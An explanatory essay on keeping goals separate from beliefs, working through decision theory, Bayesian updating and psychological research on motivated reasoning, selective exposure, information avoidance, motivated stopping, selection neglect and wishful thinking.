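# Keeping goals and beliefs apart in human and artificial minds

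## What it means to keep goals and beliefs apart

A belief represents how things are, and a goal represents how they should be. An agent needs goals to choose between actions and beliefs to predict what each action would do. Goal-belief separation means that the agent's goals do not change the probability it gives to a claim. People often fall short of this, and psychologists have studied the failure for decades, mostly as motivated reasoning. Engineers face a related problem when they build systems that have both a model of the world and a reward or an instruction. Complete separation is probably impossible for people and machines alike, because an agent with limited time has to use its goals to decide what to look at, and what it looks at can affect what it believes.

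### Directions of fit

Philosophers usually describe the difference between belief and desire as one of "direction of fit". The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he has bought the wrong things, but if the detective's list doesn't match it, the detective has made a mistake in his record, which he corrects, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, by altering his list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should change to match the world, while goals are like the shopping list because the agent tries to change the world to match them. A person who believes what he would like to be true is something like a detective who writes down what he hopes the man will buy.

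Turning this picture into a definition has proved difficult. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not p, whereas a desire that p tends to survive the perception and to dispose the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, offer counterexamples to both claims. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan really wants her team to win, but stops wanting it once the team starts losing. One could handle the driver's case by counting only perceptions that the person takes to be accurate, but taking a perception to be accurate is itself a belief, so the definition would assume what it was meant to explain.

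The objection is serious for anyone who uses direction of fit to explain what beliefs and desires are, but it matters much less here. Sobel and Copp accept that epistemic norms apply to belief and norms of practical reason to desire, and goal-belief separation needs only those norms. It also rules out influence in only one direction. Someone who learns that a medicine doesn't work will normally stop wanting to take it, and there is nothing wrong with that. The mistake is to think the medicine more likely to work because one wants it to.

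### Probability and utility as separate inputs

Decision theory gives the separation a numerical form. Its orthodox version, expected utility theory, assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility (a number for how good or bad something is) to each outcome. It then ranks actions by their probability-weighted average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, while noting that problems such as risk aversion and imprecise probabilities have produced rivals to it. In the formulation that Leonard Savage published in 1954, the value of an act f is

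U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where s runs over the possible states of the world and f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s. Beliefs enter only through P and desires only through u.

Suppose a caretaker believes the probability of a fire in his building is 0.05. Missing a fire would do 100 units of harm, and a false alarm would do 1. Assume a correct alarm does none.

| | Fire (0.05) | No fire (0.95) | Expected cost |
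|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Sound the alarm | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

He should sound the alarm even though he thinks a fire is very unlikely. If the loss from a missed fire were only 10, the expected loss from silence would be 0.5, and he should stay silent. The smaller loss changes what he should do, but he still gives a fire a probability of 0.05.

The relative harm of the two errors does change the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) derives this threshold for choices with two states and two acts. If one error is z times as harmful as the other, an agent who minimises expected harm should guard against the worse error whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + z). The threshold is 0.5 when the errors are equally harmful, 0.2 when z is 4, and 1/101, or just under 0.01, in the caretaker's case. Most of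 the drop occurs at low values of z, so even a modest difference in harm can produce behaviour that looks lopsided from outside.

A long run of false alarms is therefore poor evidence of a false belief. At a probability of 0.05, nineteen alarms in twenty will be false, and the caretaker is right to sound them all. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) makes the same argument about the body's defences. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee from any noise that carries at least a 1% chance of a lion. At that threshold, 99% of its flights will be unnecessary. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a bet that pays 10,000 dollars with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses one dollar. A person who takes it will usually lose a dollar,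 even with accurate beliefs about the odds.

Suppose the caretaker instead treats both errors as equally bad, but lets his dread of fire push his estimate from 0.05 up to 0.6. He still sounds the alarm, but the inflated estimate could mislead him in other decisions, such as whether to turn on sprinklers that would do 20 units of damage if there were no fire. At 0.05, turning them on has an expected loss of 19 and leaving them off an expected loss of 5, so they should stay off. At 0.6, the expected losses are 8 and 60, so he turns them on. An accurate probability can be used for many decisions with different stakes, but one distorted by the stakes of a single decision is reliable only for that decision, if at all.

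An observer who watches only the alarm cannot tell the two caretakers apart. McKay and Efferson distinguish a behavioural bias, an uneven pattern of errors in what an agent does, from a cognitive bias, a systematic departure of its beliefs from what the evidence supports. They show that the same behavioural bias could result from infinitely many combinations of what an agent believes and how harmful it considers each kind of error.

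Savage's theory rules out the confusion by assumption. His axiom P4 requires that the size of a prize not affect which event a person would rather bet it on. Someone who would rather bet a cup of coffee on rain tomorrow than on snow should also rather bet a car on rain. P4 is perhaps the closest that formal decision theory comes to stating goal-belief separation, but it is a condition on rational preference, and people may not meet it. With P4 and his other axioms, Savage could recover a unique probability function from an agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that this uniqueness fails in Richard Jeffrey's alternative theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the central theorem. In that theory, the same set of preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two claims is more likely. Choices alone may therefore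 not be enough to determine what an agent believes and what it wants, so a claim that some mind keeps the two apart generally needs evidence about its workings as well as its behaviour.

### Where goals may enter

Goals still have a proper role in thinking. The caretaker's goals should determine which questions he asks, since he has reason to wonder about the boiler but not to count the bricks. They should also determine how much effort he gives each question, which decision theorists measure by the value of information, the expected gain in a decision from learning something before making it. Through the costs in the table, his goals also determine which errors he should take most care to avoid, but they should not influence the probability of 0.05.

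A goal can, however, change what someone should believe by leading to an act that changes the world. A smoker who decides to quit can reasonably expect to live longer, because quitting lengthens lives. Her wish to live longer does not alone give her a reason to expect that she will. Jeffrey's theory allows for the effect of acts by making the probability of each outcome conditional on the act being considered.

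What should move a probability is evidence, and Bayes' rule says by how much. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Here H is the claim and E is the evidence. The prior is the probability of the claim before considering the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The caretaker's prior of 0.05 is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19. Suppose he now smells smoke, which he would do with probability 0.8 if there were a fire and 0.1 if there were not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 19, and the probability of a fire rises to 8/27,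 or about 0.30. The calculation does not include how bad any outcome would be. Efferson and colleagues use the rule as a benchmark for unbiased belief, without assuming that real people do the arithmetic.

The formula also shows where a wish could distort a belief. It could bias the prior or the likelihood ratio, so that welcome evidence counts for more than it should. It could also affect the earlier choice of what evidence to collect, which is harder to police because goals legitimately influence what we look at. A caretaker who hopes for a quiet night might sniff only in the rooms farthest from the boiler. Finding no smoke there is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. His belief stays sound as long as he treats it that way, rather than as though he had searched the whole building.

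### Motivated reasoning and confirmation bias

In psychology, Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, which aim at the correct conclusion, whatever it may be, from directional goals, which aim at a particular conclusion. Kunda counted reasoning under either kind of goal as motivated. Here "motivated reasoning" has the narrower meaning now common, which is reasoning biased towards what the reasoner wants to be true.

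Experimenters usually create an accuracy goal by raising the stakes of a wrong judgement without making any one answer more attractive, for example by telling people that they will have to justify their views to others. People given such a goal tend to think harder and show less of several familiar biases. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, the warning reduced bias when people received it before seeing the evidence, but had no effect when they received it afterwards, just before giving their judgement. This suggests that an accuracy goal works largely by changing how people take information in. But an accuracy goal doesn't guarantee a better answer. In another study, people who expected to justify themselves were more likely than others to let irrelevant details make their predictions less extreme, apparently because they were processing everything more thoroughly.

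People with a directional goal cannot believe whatever they like. On Kunda's account, they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their search is biased because they recall the memories and rules of inference that favour that conclusion. They don't realise that they have consulted only part of what they know, so they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, calls an "illusion of objectivity". In one study, Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong led introverts and extraverts to think either that extraversion was beneficial or that introversion was. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait. But memory limited how far their ratings shifted, and the extraverts rated themselves as considerably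 more extraverted than the introverts did in every condition.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a wish is responsible in such cases. Critics in the 1970s argued that self-serving conclusions might simply seem more plausible to people, given what they already believed. In Bayesian terms, a student who has always done well has a high prior for doing well again, whether or not she wishes to. Changing the desirability of a trait by experiment, as in the extraversion study, answers some of this objection, but perhaps not all of it. A student who has mostly succeeded, and who hears that extraverts succeed, has some reason to think herself a little more extraverted even if she doesn't care either way. A follow-up in which participants had to recall memories from their own lives is more telling. Those who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall introverted episodes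 and slower to recall extraverted ones.

The two sorts of goal can also operate together. Ellen Berscheid and colleagues had people watch a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. The viewers paid more attention to their prospective date and remembered more about that person. They also rated the person more favourably, and the extra attention did not explain this. Kunda suggests that they wanted both to know what the date was like and to find the date likeable. If so, the extra effort that came with wanting to know did not stop the wish from influencing their judgement.

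Confirmation bias differs from motivated reasoning, though the two often occur together. It means seeking or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes, whether or not one wishes it to be true. The forum post *Motivated Reasoning as Bias* illustrates the difference with a well-known experiment by Peter Wason, who asked people to discover the rule behind the number sequence 2-4-6 by proposing sequences of their own. They tended to propose sequences that fitted their current guess. They had no obvious reason to want one arithmetical rule to be correct rather than another, so the post classifies confirmation bias as a problem in reasoning that aims at accuracy. That seems right for Wason's task, but the bias can equally support beliefs people wish were true or beliefs they wish were false, so even perfect goal-belief separation would not by itself remove it. For example, a man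 who dreads illness and is convinced that he is ill may notice every ache and overlook every healthy day, which strengthens a belief he wants to be false.

### Two meanings of compartmentalisation

People sometimes call the separation of goals from beliefs "compartmentalisation", but the word can also mean fragmentation, the storage of beliefs in separate groups that a person draws on in different contexts and that may contradict one another. (Clinical psychologists also use it for a defence that keeps conflicting thoughts or feelings apart so that the person can avoid facing the conflict.) Goal-belief separation and fragmentation can occur independently. A mind's beliefs might be fully consistent with one another but all biased by its goals, or they might form several groups that disagree, each based only on the evidence available in its own context.

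Fragmentation probably makes motivated reasoning easier in people. Kunda cites findings that people endorse different attitudes, describe themselves differently and even apply different statistical rules on different occasions, mostly because their surroundings bring different parts of their knowledge to mind. She proposes that goals can have the same effect. Someone who has stored material on both sides of a question can reach the answer she prefers without inventing anything, and if her preference later changed, she might be able to justify the opposite answer from the same material.

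## How wishes shape what evidence is gathered

When the caretaker sniffs only in the rooms farthest from the boiler, his wish affects what evidence he gathers, before he has any to judge. A wish can lead people to seek agreeable evidence, avoid finding something out, or stop looking once the evidence favours what they want. There is reasonable evidence that people do all three. Whether this makes their beliefs too optimistic depends largely on whether they allow for how they gathered their evidence.

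### Choosing what to read

Selective exposure is the preference for information that supports one's existing views or decisions. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract. They then choose what to read from a list of titles or summaries, usually half supporting their position and half opposing it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 such studies, with just under 8,000 participants, and found an average preference for supporting material of 0.36 standard deviations. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* converts this figure into 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one, so about a third of the items people chose still opposed their position.

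These studies measure whether people prefer material that agrees with what they already think, so they don't show directly that wishes influence the choice. Hart and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement among people who were confident of their position (an average of 0.23) than among those who were not (0.45). Confident people should show the stronger preference if people skip the other side only to save time, because they expect its arguments to be wrong. The preference was also stronger on issues connected with people's lasting values (0.51) than on others (0.24), and it disappeared when the material came from sources with no expertise. This pattern looks more like people protecting a view they fear losing than like people saving time. But most of the comparisons are between studies that differed in other ways too, and all the factors that Hart and colleagues examined accounted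 for only about a fifth of the variation in results.

The finding about values fits the suggestion by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, that the pull towards a conclusion may depend mainly on how much it matters to a person's identity. A coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy may resist because she thinks of herself as a coffee drinker, and not only because she would miss the taste. They leave open whether this covers every case, since similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self. People also read things that don't cheer them up. Divisive material is often written to inflame, which ought to put off a reader in a good mood. Hillman (2024), in *Miserable But Validated*, investigates validation and a sense of belonging as possible reasons people read it.

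A practical need can reverse the preference. People preparing for a debate have good reason to study their opponents' arguments, and in the few groups for whom opposing material was more useful, the average preference for agreement was −0.39. It is proper for a goal to direct attention in this way. High stakes alone seem to do less. When an issue had consequences for the participants themselves, their preference for agreement was no weaker than usual, and by one method of analysis it was stronger. This is a little discouraging, because one might have hoped that people would look harder for mistakes that would harm them.

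Most of the participants were students in laboratories, and half of the results date from 1981 or earlier. Outside the laboratory, people may see one-sided evidence without choosing it. Someone whose friends all vote the same way, for example, will hear mostly one side whatever she wants to hear. Hart and colleagues cite a 1965 review in which Jonathan Freedman and David Sears found little sign that people in experiments preferred information they agreed with. Freedman and Sears accepted, however, that people met more of it in daily life because of their surroundings.

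### Declining to find out

People can also refuse information altogether. This is hard to explain with the standard theory of choice when the information is free, because a person who cares only about outcomes can learn the answer and still act as she would have without it. People who avoid free or cheap information therefore seem to care about what they believe as well as what happens to them.

Huntington's disease provides an unusually clear case. This incurable disease of the nervous system usually begins in early middle age, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. A blood test can show whether they have inherited it. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) studied 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test. They had a neurological examination and filled in questionnaires roughly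 every nine months, at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada. Over ten years about 7% chose to take the test, and only about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease. The laboratory fee was 200 to 300 dollars, perhaps twice that with the consultations that most centres require.

The result would have been useful to them. Participants who knew that they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew that they did not, and they also differed in changes to their finances and recreation. Those who remained uncertain mostly behaved as though they were in the clear. Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person gets pleasure or distress from thinking about her future before it arrives. Until she takes the test she can believe what she likes about her health, but she has to plan her life accordingly. In the model, a healthy life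 with the right plans is worth 1 and an ill one with the right plans is worth 0. Let p be the true probability that she carries the mutation, Ω the harm of planning for health and then falling ill, δ the weight she gives to anticipation and C the cost of the test. As long as p is low enough for her to tell herself that she is healthy, the test is worth

p(Ω − δ) − C.

With probability p, the test saves her from the wrong plans, a gain of Ω, but also destroys a pleasant expectation, a loss of δ. If δ is as large as Ω, she will turn down even a free test. Suppose instead that Ω is 0.4, δ is 0.3 and C is 0.06. At a risk of 0.5, the test is worth −0.01, so she declines it. If early symptoms raise the risk to 0.7, it is worth 0.01 and she takes it. Worsening signs similarly made the participants more likely to seek a test. Someone who gave no weight to anticipation would have valued the test at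 0.14 even at a risk of 0.5.

The woman in this model does not keep her goals and beliefs apart at all, because her wish for a happy prospect determines the probability she believes. But people can avoid information and still keep the two apart. She might decline the test because knowing the bad news for sure would hurt her more than knowing the good news for sure would please her, and still believe that her chance is one in two.

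The participants' estimates give some support to both descriptions. Among untested people whose examiner was more than 99% confident that they had signs of the disease, the average estimate of their own risk was 52%, and 11% put it at zero. The examiners did not tell them their conclusion, so some may not have noticed the signs. The 2013 article also reported excessive optimism among people with few signs or none, but Oster and colleagues published a correction in 2016 because they had miscalculated the actual risk against which they compared people's estimates. In the corrected results, people with few signs judged their risk correctly, and only those with more advanced signs were too optimistic. Many people therefore avoided the test without deceiving themselves about their risk.

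Even the remaining optimism may not all be wishful. Huntington's disease affects the mind as well as movement, and it can impair people's awareness of their own condition, the subject of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. Oster and colleagues considered whether mental symptoms might explain the low estimates, but argued that people with mild signs, who were unlikely to be confused, also failed to adjust their estimates. The correction greatly weakens that argument, because the clear overoptimism that remains is among the people most likely to be impaired.

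### Deciding when to stop

Kunda traces research on accuracy goals back to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which a decision maker sets a standard and searches until something meets it. A wish could lower that standard for a welcome answer and raise it for an unwelcome one, which is called motivated stopping.

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the best-known experiments on how wishes affect the search for evidence in 1992. In one, they told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some believed that a change would mean they had the deficiency, others that it would mean they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more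 likely to test themselves again. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* presents the experiment as a problem of when to end a search.

Some of this caution might be sensible. Most people are healthy, so a result that indicates illness is more surprising and therefore more likely to be a mistake. A second test may also be more useful when the first points to something serious. Another of the experiments is harder to explain this way. Participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of unflattering information one at a time, stopping when they had made up their minds. According to Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something good to say, while people who disliked him stopped after a few. They seem to have wanted a particular answer, though they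 may instead have taken his likeability as a weak sign of ability.

To see how motivated stopping affects belief, suppose a reader wants a claim to be true and starts with a prior of 0.5. She reads independent reports, each of which is favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. She keeps reading until favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by two.

By Bayes' rule, each favourable report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. When favourable reports lead by two, her odds are therefore 1.5² = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. If the claim is true, favourable reports are the more common kind and she is certain to reach that point eventually. If it is false, her chance of ever getting one ahead is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and her chance of getting two ahead is (2/3)² = 4/9. Since the two cases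 are equally likely at the start, the probability that she stops is

½ × 1 + ½ × 4/9 = 13/18, or about 0.72.

In the other 28% of cases the claim is false, unfavourable reports accumulate, and her belief falls towards 0. Her average belief is 0.72 × 0.69 + 0.28 × 0, which is 0.5, the same as her starting belief. The table compares her with someone who reads only two reports, and with a less patient reader who also gives up when unfavourable reports lead by four.

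| When the reader stops | Ends at 0.69 | Other results | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two reports | 26% | 48% at 0.50, 26% at 0.31 | 0.50 |
| When two ahead | 72% | 28% falling towards 0 | 0.50 |
| When two ahead or four behind | 64% | 36% at 0.16 | 0.50 |

Motivated stopping makes the welcome belief almost three times as common as it is after two reports. The reader pays for this with a smaller number of much larger disappointments. The average cannot move, because for anyone who follows Bayes' rule the prior already equals the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities:

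P(H) = Σ P(e) × P(H | e),

where the sum runs over everything she might observe. The same equation covers a choice of newspaper or a refusal to take a test, provided that she allows for the way she came by the evidence. In the stopping example this takes no special effort. She stops because of the reports she has read, and she has already counted them.

Motivated stopping still does some harm. Of the claims at which she stops, 69% are true, so her belief is accurate as a probability, but she ends up thinking that nearly half of the false claims are more likely true than not. More reading would have corrected her. Motivated stopping can also make people disagree. A second reader might hope the claim is false and stop when unfavourable reports lead by two. If two favourable reports come first and four unfavourable ones follow, the first reader stops at 0.69 after two reports, while the second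 reads all six and stops at 0.31. Neither has made an error in reasoning, and they would agree if they pooled what they had read.

### When people forget the selection

The average shifts only if people mishandle the evidence. Suppose the first reader calls a friend only when favourable reports get two ahead. The friend also starts at 0.5, and he knows about her habit. When she calls, he is right to move to 0.69. As weeks go by without a call, he should become doubtful, and eventually almost certain that the claim is false. But if he doesn't realise that her silence is evidence, he will stay at 0.5. His average belief is then 0.72 × 0.69 + 0.28 × 0.5, or 0.64. Much the same could happen within one mind if the reader remembered the searches that ended well and forgot the ones that went nowhere.

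The friend's mistake is selection neglect, which means treating selected evidence as if it were a fair sample. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested for it in people who knew exactly how a computer was filtering their evidence. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more of the numbers, favouring those on the same side of 100 as the guess. After a guess of "above", for example, it showed every remaining number over 100 and added lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Enke paid participants for accuracy, and they had to correctly answer questions about how the computer chose before they could begin.

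Suppose the first number is 130, the participant guesses "above", and the computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. The two remaining numbers must be below 100, or the computer would have shown them. A number below 100 is 70 on average, so the best estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110. Someone who averages only the four visible numbers will get 130, which is 20 too high.

A control group saw a 70 or a 130 wherever the first group saw nothing, so they had the same information without having to infer any of it. Enke found that the first group's estimates were skewed well towards the side of the first number, compared with the control group's. Of the participants whose answers followed a stable, identifiable pattern, 87% either corrected fully for the selection or ignored it completely. Someone who looked only at the overall average would wrongly conclude that everybody corrected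 a little.

People who ignored the missing numbers might have found the correction too difficult, or might never have thought of it. Several treatments point to the second explanation. In one, Enke removed the selection problem by hiding four numbers at random and showing four others. Participants knew what the hidden numbers would be on average, yet many still averaged only the visible ones. In another pair, a hidden number had to be 70 whenever the first guess was "above", so the correction was equally easy in both. The visible numbers were all 70 or 130 in the simpler version but more varied in the other. People spent longer on the more varied version but neglected the hidden numbers more often, presumably because the arithmetic left them less attention for anything else. A short on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half.

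The effect of the reminder fits a view in *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), a theoretical paper on learning from sequences that end early. In that view, people are most likely to neglect selection when nothing in the data draws attention to it. People seldom get such reminders in ordinary life. A newspaper does not list the stories it left out, and a person who stops looking after the first good news does not see what she would have found next.

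Enke's participants had no reason to prefer a high number to a low one, so selection neglect doesn't depend on a wish. But a wish can give the resulting errors a consistent direction. If people gather evidence with no preference, neglecting the selection will push their beliefs towards whatever their surroundings show them, but if they look for good news, it will push their beliefs towards what they hoped. Because the computer chose the evidence, the experiment is less informative about how people treat selections they make themselves. They might be more aware of their own choices than of a computer's, but the "illusion of objectivity" that Kunda described suggests that they often overlook their own choices too.

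## How wishes shape what evidence is taken to show

A wish can also affect how a person interprets evidence they already have. People may look harder for faults in unwelcome evidence (uneven scrutiny), or change their beliefs more in response to welcome evidence than to equally strong unwelcome evidence (uneven updating). Both patterns appear often, but showing that a wish causes them is much harder, because people usually wish for things they already have some reason to believe.

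### The death penalty experiment

In the classic demonstration, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited students who supported or opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For some students, the first study appeared to show that the death penalty deters murder and the second that it doesn't. For the rest, the experimenters swapped the results.

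Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and they criticised whichever method had produced the result they disliked. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they favoured it more, and opponents said they opposed it more.

The students' prior beliefs could explain their responses without any influence from their wishes. Someone who supports the death penalty probably thought that it deterred murder before she came to the laboratory, and a surprising result is a reason to suspect the study that produced it. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) describes several Bayesian accounts of confirmation bias that rest on this idea, in which people use a report to judge the claim and the reliability of its source at the same time.

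Suppose a study is equally likely to be sound, so that it always gets the right answer, or worthless, so that it gives either answer with equal probability. A supporter of the death penalty thinks it 80% likely that the penalty deters. She should expect a sound study to find deterrence with probability 0.8, and a worthless one to find it with probability 0.5. If a study finds deterrence, the chance that it is sound rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%. If it finds none, the chance falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. An opponent who thinks deterrence 20% likely should make the opposite judgements. Each side should think a study that contradicts its view is much less likely to be sound than one that supports it, even if nobody cares which answer is right.

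The example does not justify a move to the extremes. A finding of deterrence has probability 0.75 if the penalty deters and 0.25 if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A finding of no deterrence has a ratio of 1/3, so a student who reads both should end where she began. The students may not really have moved, since the experimenters relied on the students' own descriptions of how their views had changed. Even if they did move, a wish may not be the cause. A supporter might judge the unwelcome study less reliable because of her prior, and then weigh both studies by her new opinion of them, which uses the prior twice. In the example, she would multiply her odds by 4.2 for the welcome study but divide them by only 1.8 for the unwelcome one, moving from 80% to 90%. A person with no stake in the answer could make the same mistake.

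### The identification problem

Economists and statisticians call it an identification problem when different causes would produce the same data. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand described this problem in studies of political reasoning in 2020. In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign people information that is favorable or unfavorable to their party, then compare their reactions. This randomizes the information but not what people wish were true. Supporters of different parties also differ in their prior beliefs and in the sources they trust, and either difference, rather than their wishes, could explain why they react differently.

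James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument about climate change in 2019. A person who rejects a scientific report may want very much to reach the right answer, but trust other sources more than she trusts scientists. She might change her mind if a source she trusts gave her the same information, whereas a person who is protecting a conclusion might well find fault with that source too.

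Party is also an imperfect guide to what a person wants. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a distinction between surface attitudes, such as a view on a particular climate policy, and the "attitude roots" beneath them, such as a political identity. These roots can explain why the same people resist evidence on subjects as different as guns and the climate. But some conservatives strongly favour measures against climate change and some liberals strongly oppose them, so a researcher who relies on political identity will sometimes get the direction of a person's wish wrong. Asking people directly about climate change avoids this error but makes the identification problem worse, because their answers will reflect their beliefs as well as their wishes.

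Researchers have two good ways to avoid the problem. They can create a wish and assign it to people at random, or they can choose evidence that people's prior beliefs give them no reason to weigh unevenly. A weaker but still useful approach is to compare people's updating with Bayes' rule, both when they care about the answer and when they don't.

### Feedback about one's own ability

Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, took the third approach. They gave people imperfect feedback on their test performance and compared the resulting changes in belief with those Bayes' rule required. They could do this because they knew how reliable the feedback was.

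One can describe uneven updating by adding a weight, β, to the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + β × log(likelihood ratio)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a β of 1 for all evidence. Someone with a β below 1 changes her beliefs too little, which psychologists call conservatism. If her β is larger for good news than for bad, her updating is asymmetric.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in the top half of her group, and each message she gets about this is right three times in four. The likelihood ratio is then 3 for a good message and 1/3 for a bad one, so one of each should leave her at 50%. If she raises these ratios to a power β of 0.8 for good news and 0.5 for bad, one of each leaves her at 58% instead, and ten of each leave her at 96%. Conservatism alone would not have this effect, because a β of 0.5 for both kinds of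 news would leave her at 50%.

Möbius and colleagues found that people gave substantially more weight to positive feedback than to negative, and changed their beliefs too little overall. Both biases were much smaller in a control experiment that did not involve participants' egos, which counts against the idea that people simply find Bayes' rule difficult. The two biases may also work together. Giving extra weight to good news raises a person's confidence, and giving less weight to all news protects that confidence from a run of bad luck.

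People acted on their inflated beliefs. When the experimenters changed participants' beliefs about their ability, their willingness to enter a competition also changed, by about as much among the more biased participants as among the less biased. People apparently could not correct for their bias when deciding, like the caretaker who turns on the sprinklers because dread has made him think a fire is more likely.

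The control experiment is an imperfect comparison because judgements about oneself differ from neutral ones in other ways besides being potentially flattering. For instance, people know far more about their own past performance. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* that later studies of feedback about ability have given mixed results. Asymmetric updating about oneself is probably real, but it seems to depend on circumstances that researchers have not fully worked out.

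The influence of a wish on belief may grow with time. In 2020 Florian Zimmermann published an experiment in which people took an intelligence test and learned how they compared with some of the others. Soon afterwards, their beliefs reflected good and bad feedback alike and showed little sign of a wish. A month later the good feedback still affected their beliefs, but the effect of the bad feedback had largely faded, and people were worse at recalling it. Zimmermann also found that paying people to remember correctly could reduce the bias, which suggests that some of the bad news was still in memory but people had failed to retrieve it. This is close to Kunda's account, in which a wish influences which memories come to mind.

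### Judgements under threat

Engelmann and colleagues created a wish in their participants by attaching a threat to one of two patterns, such as a striped patch tilted left or right. Participants had to say which pattern had appeared on a screen. If it was the threatening one, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money during the next eight seconds. If it was the other, they were safe. Their answer did not affect the risk, and a correct answer could earn a bonus in either case, so they did best by reporting what they had seen.

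Engelmann and colleagues kept changing which pattern carried the threat, so each participant judged left-tilted patches both when they were dangerous and when they were safe. An existing opinion about left-tilted patches therefore could not explain a difference between the two conditions. The researchers measured wishful thinking as participants' accuracy on safe patterns minus their accuracy on threatening ones.

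| Task | Threat | Participants | Bonus for accuracy | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one briefly shown patch | Electric shock | 60 | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| Judge one briefly shown patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 221 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| Judge a sequence of eight patches | Loss of £1 | 426 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| Say which colour most of 100 dots are | Loss of £1 | 407 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |

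On average, people identified 78.1% of safe patterns correctly but only 69.8% of threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing. The gap was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart, and in the shock experiment it was statistically significant only for the hardest patterns.

In the shock experiment, participants also reported how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewards honest probabilities. The threat affected these reports about as much as it affected accuracy, which suggests that participants weren't just pressing the reassuring key without believing it. On average, they gave a probability of 48.6% to having seen the threatening pattern, although it appeared half the time. This difference is small but informative, because even a person who looked selectively would have averaged 50% if she had allowed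 for her selective looking.

Most economic theories of self-deception treat it as a bargain, in which a person gains comfort and pays for it with worse decisions. Engelmann and colleagues began with a model of this kind. It gives the amount of wishful thinking, W, as

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ),

where σ is how prone the person is to anxiety, q is the chance that the threat will be carried out if the threatening pattern has appeared, and Z is the harm it would do. M is the prize for accuracy. λ is the mental cost of departing from the evidence, which is higher when the evidence is clear. According to the formula, people should deceive themselves less when accuracy pays more, and more when they have more to lose.

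The results gave little support to either prediction. In the second experiment, the gap was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 with a bonus of £8. When the possible loss rose from £0.10 to £5, people reported more anxiety, but the gap grew by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. Participants took longer over well-paid answers and reported concentrating harder, so they had noticed the bonus. With the £8 bonus, they judged 60.3% of threatening patterns correctly, against 71.2% of patterns in trials with no threat, a difference worth about £0.87 in expected earnings.

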